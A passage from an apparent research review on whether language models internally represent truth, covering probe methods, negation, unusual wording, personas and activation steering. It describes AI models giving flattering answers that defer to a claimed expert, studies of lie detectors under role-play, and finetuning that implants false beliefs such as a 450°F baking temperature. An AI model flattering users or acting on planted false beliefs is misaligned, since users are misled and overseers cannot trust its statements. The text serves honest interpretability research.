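To check this, they used a dataset described by Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, whose labels show whether each event mentioned in a document happened. Ravfogel and colleagues kept about 71,000 mentions with certain labels, from 2,913 documents, and counted a proportion of 0.0209 as certainly false. If false mentions were scattered independently, the probability that two mentions from the same document were both false would be 0.0209² ≈ 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. This gives

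P(second is false, given that the first is false) ≈ 0.0009 ÷ 0.0209 ≈ 0.043.

So one false mention raises the chance that another is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

These figures support the hypothesis less than they appear to, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. One sentence in the dataset describes a driver who applied the brakes but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" is labelled certainly false because it didn't happen, although the sentence may be true. Li and colleagues told their annotators to rely only on the text, not on anything else they knew. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) built the underlying collection from Wikipedia, where editors try to remove false claims. The count shows that events that didn't happen tend to appear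 together, as they might in an article about a failed expedition.

The hypothesis is still plausible, since hoax sites and careful reference works both exist. Researchers could test it better by taking claims that fact-checkers have rated and checking whether the false ones cluster by document.

The measured effect is also small. With the usual penalty of −ln p, knowing the first mention's label lowers the average penalty for predicting the second's by only about 0.0002. Any one pair therefore provides little incentive, though evidence from many statements on a page would add up.

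### Texts of four words

To test whether such an incentive could produce a truth signal, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a very simple kind of text. Each text names a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". The texts have no style, so a model can identify a false one only from the facts.

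Consider how a model should predict the last word. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ. If it uses the first pair, it can be nearly certain of "Tokyo" after "France Paris" and spread its probability over all the attributes after "France Lima". When there are many attributes, this lowers the average penalty by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The saving is largest, about 0.69, when half the texts are true. When 99% are true, it falls to about 0.056, which is still far more than the saving in the Wikipedia data.

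This only helps a model that has already learned that Paris goes with France. The order of learning was consistent with this when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on texts of which 99% were true. The model had memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even in false texts. A probe could not tell true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model's confidence in the correct attribute fell when the first pair was wrong.

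The mechanism compares the attribute stored in the model with the one in the text. The two contribute to the activations with opposite signs, so they cancel if they match. In an invented example with two activations, the first records any mismatch and the second supports the stored answer for the next subject. A true text might give (0, 1), while two false texts give (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The true point lies midway between the false ones, so no straight line can separate it from both.

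Transformers also rescale their activations to a standard length, a step called normalisation. If that length is 1, the true point stays at (0, 1), but the false ones move to about (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32). A horizontal line at height 0.6 now separates the true point from the false ones, so the vertical direction has become a truth direction. Normalisation also makes the support for the remembered answer about three times as large in the true text as in the false text, so the model predicts "Tokyo" more confidently in the true text.

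The fully trained model developed the signal only if some of the texts were false. When 99.9% of the texts were true, the signal still appeared, but later.

In this experiment, "true" means whatever attribute the training texts usually give a subject. If they usually placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model would treat "Rome" as true. The false attributes were random, so only the true ones could be memorised. But real falsehoods are often consistent. Believers in a conspiracy theory, for example, repeat the same claims.

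Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how the consistency of errors affects a model's preference for correct answers, using maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would divide its probability equally between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, showing no preference for correct solutions. Smaller models showed no preference even when the errors were random, and the 86-million-weight model slightly favoured the correct solution with one other false rule. Despite these exceptions, the results suggest that learning to predict text favours consistent solutions, and favours correct ones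 mainly when the errors are inconsistent.

### Tests on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained transformers of two to nine layers on ordinary sentences about topics such as where people worked. They always paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models again memorised the facts first and developed a truth signal later. This shows that the mechanism isn't limited to four-word texts, but the researchers had built the pairing into the data.

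Pretrained models are a harder test, because nobody arranged their training text to fit the hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers pushed the activations in one layer along the truth direction, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

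A truth signal can make a model less truthful. After several falsehoods, a model that imitates text well should predict more of them, and the signal helps it recognise when to do so. This supports the view that predicting text can require distinguishing true from false, but it doesn't mean that truth is the model's objective.

They also examined copies of the model Pythia-6.9B that its developers released from different points in its training. The probe's task was to classify the context, meaning the sentences before a final statement, as true or false. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

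| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The match with the small model is only partial. In the real model, the signal kept strengthening after the model had learned most of the facts, but it began to appear while the model was still learning them, and it grew gradually. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation produces the signal in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possible ones.

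### What kind of writer is speaking

An older explanation, suggested by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, is that models learn to group writers who resemble one another. A health agency and a quality newspaper might share a formal style and many beliefs, and so belong to the same "persona". A model that recognises the persona can predict what such a writer would say on a new subject. It can then tell truth from falsehood across subjects, even though no single writer is right about everything.

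Joshi and colleagues first probed Alpaca, an early chatbot, as it read TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. The probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 0.65, which was better than chance. Alpaca hadn't answered yet, so the probe must have picked up something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

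They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead reduced it to about 10%. This looks like a switch from imitating one kind of writer to imitating another, but the model could also have exploited patterns in TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues note, for example, that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error.

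Their experiment with invented arithmetic is more informative. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 (by addition) or 1 (by subtraction). Small models learned from equations labelled with the name of a "writer". When some writers used the true meaning of every operator, a model gave true answers for a new writer who had been reliable on three operators, even on a fourth that it had never seen this writer use. When each of the main writers was reliable on different operators, the model tended to give false answers for the same new writer. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whoever the writer was. The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the writer.

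Later work supports the idea that models learn how reliable a source is. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two named outlets. The training data also included descriptions without a source, which matched one outlet more often than the other. The trained model gave the more reliable outlet's answers.

Telling a model how reliable a source is can also affect its answers directly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested prompts that attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source was right. Google's Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. Giving weight to a source with a good record is reasonable, so these results don't show that the models were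 indifferent to truth.

### Truth or the reliability of the source

A probe might therefore be detecting whether a statement is true or whether its source is usually truthful. In the four-word texts, the two can't be separated, because either both attributes are correct or neither is guaranteed to be. The signal that improves the last prediction is strictly about the reliability of the whole text. But since those texts have no style, the model can judge their reliability only by checking the first statement against its memory. This signal therefore depends on a truth check, at least against what the training text usually says. Real text also contains clues such as style and names, and a model that relied on those could judge reliability without checking whether any statement is true.

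Role-play helps separate the two because it changes the speaker while the facts stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which the model seemed to have claimed spiritual powers. For questions about those claims, the signal reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the signal flipped as the model switched sides. An openly fictional story had much less effect.

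This suggests that the signal partly reflects what the current speaker would call true. But the scores for answers to basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. If the signal measured only the speaker's general reliability, those scores should have changed too.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared two kinds of false claim: those a historical figure would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and those he would have rejected. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the figure raised the scores of the claims he would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. These claims still fared better than the ones he would have rejected, so the role had some influence. It is unclear why the effect was so much smaller than in Gemma, though the two experiments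 used different models and subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues found little difference between statements in the user's message and statements in the model's own.

The claims that the figures would have believed scored 0.43 after the training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. So they scored well above ordinary falsehoods even when the model wasn't playing anyone. Perhaps the signal responds to how plausible a claim is or how often people have written it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track a related property of this kind.

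An experiment that could decide the matter would vary truth, common opinion and source independently. Researchers would need to control the training text, so that they knew which errors most writers repeated and which sources were usually right. They could then compare the signal for statements like these:

| Statement and source | Signal follows truth | Signal follows what most texts say | Signal follows the source |
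|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact, in a chain email | High | High | Low |
| Obvious falsehood, in an encyclopedia | Low | Low | High |
| Popular error, in an encyclopedia | Low | High | High |
| Correction of that error, in a chain email | High | Low | Low |

The first two rows separate a signal about the source from the others, and the role-play results suggest that the source explains at most part of the signal. Only the last two rows separate truth from common opinion, and much of the existing work leaves such cases out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes can recover a model's "default belief", the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant, while it plays a character who denies it. The test discards every question that the assistant gets wrong, to make sure that the model knows the answer. That makes sense for detecting lies, but it also removes popular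 errors that the assistant shares.

A model could pass on the last two rows only if the training text contained some clue that the majority was wrong. One clue would be that the few writers who reject the error are usually right about other things, as with the reference works that outweighed the gossip sites on where the singer came from. The model would then have used the reliability of sources to find the truth, and its signal could still be about the statement itself. To check, researchers could put the correction in an unsigned note whose style gives no hint of its source. If the signal stayed high, it would no longer depend on who seemed to be speaking.

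## Whether internal truth signals survive changes of wording and subject

A probe that separates true from false statements about cities may be detecting a signal for truth, or something that correlates with truth only in statements about cities. More tests on similar statements may not show which, because the correlation could hold there too. Researchers therefore train a probe on one kind of statement and test it on another, where other cues are missing or correlate with falsehood instead.

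They often use the same score as Ravfogel and colleagues did for Pythia, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A score near 0 means that the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but ranks the false ones above the true ones.

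Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold for classifying a statement as true. If two true statements score 0.4 and 0.3 and two false ones score 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four as false, so accuracy is only 50%.

### A probe without labels

People write the labels for true and false statements, so a probe trained on labels might learn what people think. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They relied on the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They took yes-or-no questions and answered each one both ways, which gives a statement S and its negation. Their probe turned the activations for each into a probability, and training adjusted the probe to minimise the loss

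[p(S) − (1 − p(not S))]² + min{p(S), p(not S)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting one half every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p(S) | p(not S) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
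| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss would be equally low if the probe gave S 0.05 and its negation 0.95. Training can therefore sort the statements into two groups, but someone still has to work out which group is true.

A probe could also reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No". Burns and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting the average activations for each kind of answer. But *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) objects that other properties also flip under negation, such as being commonly believed. Suppose 97% of people believe cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the other 3% believe it doesn't. A probe that reported the share of believers would give the claim 0.97 and its negation 0.03, for a loss of 0.0009. Its loss would be high only on claims that divide opinion.

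This is a serious objection, because the loss was supposed to make the probe independent of human opinion. A low loss shows that the probe detects some property that a statement has when its negation lacks it, but not which property.

### A classifier that sees only the words

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) returned to using labelled statements. It tested models from Meta's Llama 2 family on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Its probe was the direction from the centre of the false cluster to the centre of the true cluster. Its main argument was that a probe trained on one set of statements often worked on another.

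*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checks that argument most directly, by giving the same task to a classifier without a language model. The classifier's only input was which words and short runs of letters a statement contained, so it had no information about cities or Spanish. If it had matched the probes, we could have learned nothing about the models' activations from the probes' scores.

On statements like "x is larger than y", the classifier was right 99% of the time, presumably because a sentence that starts with a high number is usually true. A probe trained and tested on those statements therefore shows very little. On plain statements about cities, the classifier did no better than guessing. Garg then trained it on some sets of statements, tested it on others and compared its accuracy with the figures that Marks and Tegmark had published:

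| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

With number comparisons as training and translations as the test, the probes covered most of the distance between the classifier and a perfect score:

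(0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94.

The wording of "Sixty is larger than fifty" doesn't help anyone judge whether the Spanish word "gato" means "cat". The activations for the two kinds of statement must share something that separates true from false, and the classifier couldn't get it from the text.

The last two rows show worse results. After training on "larger than", the classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cue it had learned now indicated the opposite. The probe for the 13B model did almost as badly, and the one for the 70B model was close to guessing. On negated statements about cities, the 70B model's probe was right only 37% of the time. So the probes failed when one word changed within the same subject, even though they had worked across unrelated subjects.

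The training sets explain much of this. In the two successful cases, the probe was trained on a form of sentence together with its opposite, so a cue that went with truth in one form went with falsehood in the other. The balanced version of FEVER used the same principle. A probe trained on only one form can learn a cue that matches truth in that form instead of learning truth itself.

Garg's comparison rules out wording as an explanation for the successful transfers, but not common opinion. Every dictionary gives the same meaning for "gato", so a signal that tracks what most writers say would separate true statements about the word from false ones just as well.

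### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann's other criticism concerns negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, a small neural network, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B. After training on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, the probe was right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which its training had left out. When they changed statements like "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

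When Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain scientific facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that had learned the label for "The earth orbits the sun" still did little better than guessing on its negation. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned some feature that accompanied truth in the training statements.

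One candidate is whether the words in a statement belong together. "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" do, with or without a "not" between them. Suppose a model has one activation for this and another for truth:

| Statement | Words belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | −1 | −1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris | 1 | −1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome | −1 | 1 |

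The two columns are identical for the plain statements, so a probe trained on such statements can't distinguish between the columns. If it uses only the first column, it misclassifies every negated statement. If it adds the columns, the plain statements score 2 and −2, but both negated ones score 0, which doesn't separate true from false. Either way, the probe would fail on negated statements even though the model has a perfect signal for truth.

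Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that models' activations contain two directions of this kind. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between them changes from layer to layer. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. The probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

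At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more. The early layers seem to represent which words go together, and the later ones seem to incorporate the effect of "not".

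This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used layers 52, 56 and the last of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers. Their model may have been the problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight models. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the probes transferred on none of the topics. With Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B they transferred on four, and with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on all six. The type of probe made a negligible difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues infer that weaker models don't represent truth consistently, whatever the probe.

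They set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also chose a single layer for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 12, around the depth where Poulis and colleagues found an even mixture of the two directions, so a later layer might have done better. In the older family, greater capability didn't reliably mean a better probe, since the 70B model's probe did much worse on negated cities than the 13B model's.

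Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested new probes on the negated statements themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small neural-network probe separated true from false as well as it had on the plain statements. The information was present in both cases, but not necessarily along the same direction.

Levinstein and Herrmann were right that a probe can look like a truth detector but detect something else. But the later work shows that a probe may fail on statements containing "not" because of its training statements, the layer it reads or the model, so this failure is weak evidence that the model has no signal for truth.

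### Unfamiliar wording

If a model's internal signal tracks truth, it should survive unusual wording. A reader can tell that "In Rome, the Eiffel Tower is" is false, although hardly anyone writes that way. Haller and colleagues rewrote true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation and the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models, using simple true-or-false statements and answers to questions from three benchmarks.

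They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which rises as the wording gets more unusual. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely options.

Linear and small neural-network probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but did worse as perplexity rose. This decline appeared across the benchmarks and in most of the models. It was steep for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while Gemma 3 4B hardly declined at all. On one benchmark of exam questions, Haller and colleagues also tested only the questions that the 8B model normally answered correctly, and the signal weakened just as fast.

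Even after retraining on untidy sentences, the probes separated true from false less well than on tidy ones. The drop therefore can't be explained by the probes having learned only from tidy sentences. The activations themselves must have become less informative, at least to probes of these types.

Haller and colleagues also gave the model six examples, asked it whether a statement was true, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. For the simple statements, the model's answers became unreliable faster than the probes did, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes. So when the wording became strange, the activations still held information about truth that didn't reach the answer.

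Haller and colleagues conclude that models recognise truth largely by a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. But part of the decline may reflect flaws in the altered statements rather than in the models. Enough typos make a sentence hard for anyone to read, and one wrong letter can turn Iran into Iraq and make a true statement false. Translation programs also make mistakes, which could explain why translation caused a larger decline than expected from the perplexity of the translated statements. Having people judge the same altered statements would show how much of the decline to expect from a reader who knows the facts.

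Even so, the result fits poorly with a simple truth-tracking explanation. A signal that depended only on where the tower is would stay the same when the words of the sentence were reordered.

### Sums, quiz answers and flattery

Poulis and colleagues tested arithmetic and geography, which, like Spanish translations and number comparisons, differ a good deal in subject. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and paired statements about cities. The sums and the city statements have no obvious common feature other than being correct or incorrect.

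Probes transferred poorly to problems with more steps. A probe trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Counting had a similar effect. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, requires the same kind of knowledge as the simple statements, but a probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on it. A probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so the model's internal state contained some information about whether the statement was true.

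Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions. An 8B model may be unable to calculate (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) without writing out its working. In that case, we wouldn't expect its activations to show whether the proposed answer is right.

They also found that asking the model for a verdict changes the signal. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction for the simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in some layers when it was present. The signal researchers find when a model only reads "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" may therefore not be the one that leads it to answer "False" when a user asks.

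Bao and colleagues tested a practical use by training a probe on simple statements and applying it to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. The model was right 55.3% of the time. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. From these figures, we calculate that it accepted about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. What the probe learned from simple statements therefore carried over only partly to trivia.

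For another benchmark, the prompt included five worked examples. Making three of them wrong had almost no effect on how well the probe judged the last answer. This is some evidence that the signal was about that answer rather than how reliable the whole text seemed.

A model can also give a false answer to please someone. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, began with five kinds of truth, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

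| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

For the ethical statements, "true" means that people generally consider the behaviour right. Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others. This transfer is impressive, but it complicates the idea that the signal is for truth about the world, because Frodo is fictional and telling the jury the correct information is a good act rather than a fact. A signal shared by all five kinds might be closer to what a well-informed person would endorse.

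Ying and colleagues then built a set of flattering answers. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise ("I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley") and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The probes scored only about 0.55 at distinguishing these lies from cases in which the model kept its answer.

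These may not have been lies. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics, and a student who hears it may change her mind. If something similar happened in the model, it would represent its new answer as true, and a truth probe would have no lie to detect.

The probes did equally badly on another set, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie in this set, because it broke the user's expectation. The probes' score of about 0.55 matches neither a probe for literal truth, which would get these labels backwards and score near 0, nor a probe for doing what the user expects, which would score near 1.

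A probe trained on all the sets at once did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this to show that there is a general truth direction as well as narrower ones. To find the narrower ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes, each on a single kind of statement. These probes still worked on their own kind but performed close to chance on the others. They describe truth directions as a spectrum, from those that work everywhere to those that work on one subject.

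The evidence for narrow truth signals is stronger than the evidence for general ones. The 70B model has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, so a probe could easily add several narrow signals together into what looks like one general direction. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. A more convincing test would exclude one kind of lie from the probe's training data entirely, then check whether the probe detects it. Their results on flattery suggest that it might not.

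Post-training appears to change how these signals relate to each other. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on flattering answers in the pretrained versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this could help explain why chat models flatter users more. The two changes occur together, but nobody has shown that one causes the other. A probe that works on a pretrained model may therefore work less well on the chatbot that developers make from it.

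### Statements with nothing to go on

A probe that can output only "true" or "false" must output one of them even when the model has no basis for either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", using two names they invented. A model has no support for this statement or its negation, but the loss that Burns and colleagues used would push the probe's output towards 0 or 1, because the second term of the loss penalises an output of one half.

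Real names raise a similar problem. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau. A probe trained to label the statement false may then learn to reproduce the researchers' label instead of detecting anything the model has stored.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that can answer "neither" as well as "true" or "false". It examines the activations at every token, not just the last, because a statement about a city may become true or false at the name of the country, and the activations at the full stop may not contain that information. They tested it on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They report that truth and falsehood aren't represented symmetrically in the activations, and that "neither" has its own signal. Some common probes did worse than asking the model directly.

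If models do have such a signal, it counts against the idea that they merely sort statements by whether they sound right or wrong. But all three of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's examples of "neither" statements contain made-up words, such as "candigemia", so the signal may only mark unfamiliar words. A better test would use familiar words in a claim that no writer has settled, such as "One rivet in the Eiffel Tower is Italian". If the probe classified that as "neither" and "The Eiffel Tower is Italian" as "false", there would be much stronger evidence that the signal reflects what the model can judge.

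### Changing the signal

A high-scoring probe shows that information is present in the activations. Bao and colleagues ruled out one way the probe itself could have created that information. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The scores fell from a perfect 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the information depends on what the model learned in training.

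Two questions remain open. The first is whether the probes detect truth or widely accepted belief. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between the two, and for most of the statements in these experiments, the facts and accepted beliefs agree. TruthfulQA is an exception because it includes popular errors. Haller and colleagues found that a probe could separate true from false TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of at least 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before they altered the wording. But they trained that probe on other TruthfulQA answers, so it could have learned patterns peculiar to the benchmark. Training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on popular errors would be more informative.

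The other gap is whether the model uses the information. As with Othello-GPT, researchers can test this by editing the activations and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark shifted a Llama 2 model's activations along the truth direction while it processed a statement it was supposed to label true or false, and the label tended to change accordingly. In that setting, the label depended on something that also separates true from false on other subjects. The experiment doesn't close the first gap, because a signal for common opinion could control the label in the same way.

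Ying and colleagues looked at answers to questions instead of verdicts. They took 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer).

They then shifted the activations in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B along each of their directions. The narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction for flattery lowered it even more.

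The effects were smallest where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Where it was already most confident in the right one, the narrow directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. So the shifts mostly changed the model's confidence and seldom its answer. When they helped, they made the wrong answer less probable and left the probability of the correct answer about the same.

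Surprisingly, the direction that works best as a detector across subjects makes answers worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes signals about facts with signals about flattery, and that only the narrower signals affect what the model writes. If so, the model may have no single mechanism for checking whether a statement is true before it answers. It could use one signal for where cities are and another for what medicines treat, and a researcher's probe would combine them. But the effects were small and came from one layer of one fairly small model. A similar shift tended to help in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, though on much simpler sentences.

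## Whether a model that says "false" reasons as if the claim were false

If a model's answer of "False" expresses a judgement about the Eiffel Tower, and not only the way people write about false claims, the model should also avoid relying on the claim in its inferences, estimates and choices.

Suppose a model has just called "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" false. A tester can follow up with three questions that don't mention the move or the word "false":

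| Kind of use | Question | Answer without the claim | Answer that relies on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "Which river can I see from the top of the Eiffel Tower?" | The Seine | The Tiber |
| Estimate | "How long does it take to get from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower?" | Several hours, by plane | Under an hour, by bus |
| Choice | "I have one free afternoon in Rome. Should I see the Pantheon or the Eiffel Tower?" | The Pantheon | Either |

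If the model had named the Tiber, that would have shown that it wasn't using its verdict in its reasoning. Its correct answers are weaker evidence that it was, because a model that only repeated what guidebooks say would also name the Seine.

Some older models deny a claim but then answer a question that assumes it is true. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found that several models denied there is any evidence that vaccines contain microchips. But when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", two of them, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations. A model that had judged the claim false should have rejected the question's premise.

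Such failures show that a model's verdict on a claim can conflict with how it uses that claim in other answers. To test whether the two ever depend on the same thing, researchers can change what a model has learned about the claim and check whether its verdict and its other answers change together.

### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on documents that took false claims for granted. They used 24 claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (350°F is normal). For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and academic papers. The training data also included an equal number of ordinary web pages.

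They measured how deeply the model held a claim in three ways. They tested whether it used the claim by setting tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for bakeries or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether the claim survived scrutiny by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking what it "actually" believed, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used truth probes to check whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

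The trained models usually relied on the claim in the tasks and maintained it under pressure. The main exceptions were claims that Slocum and colleagues call egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. One response mentioned that people commonly recommend 350°F but still gave 450°F as the answer.

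These results are hard to explain if a model only attaches familiar comments to familiar passages. Code for an oven looks nothing like a news article about cakes, yet training on such articles changed the temperature in the code. The model's direct answers and its use of the claim changed together, as they should if both depend on the same stored information. (Another language model judged the responses, and the researchers left out those it found ambiguous, so the models may have been less consistent than the results suggest.)

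Using a claim in tasks is not enough to show that a model believes it, though. When convincing instructions at the start of the conversation asserted the claim, untrained models also used it in the tasks, but they often dropped it once challenged. They behaved like a copywriter who uses a claim she thinks is false and admits it when asked. A standard truth probe mostly classified the claim as true for both trained and untrained models, so it didn't distinguish a claim the model would defend from one it would give up.

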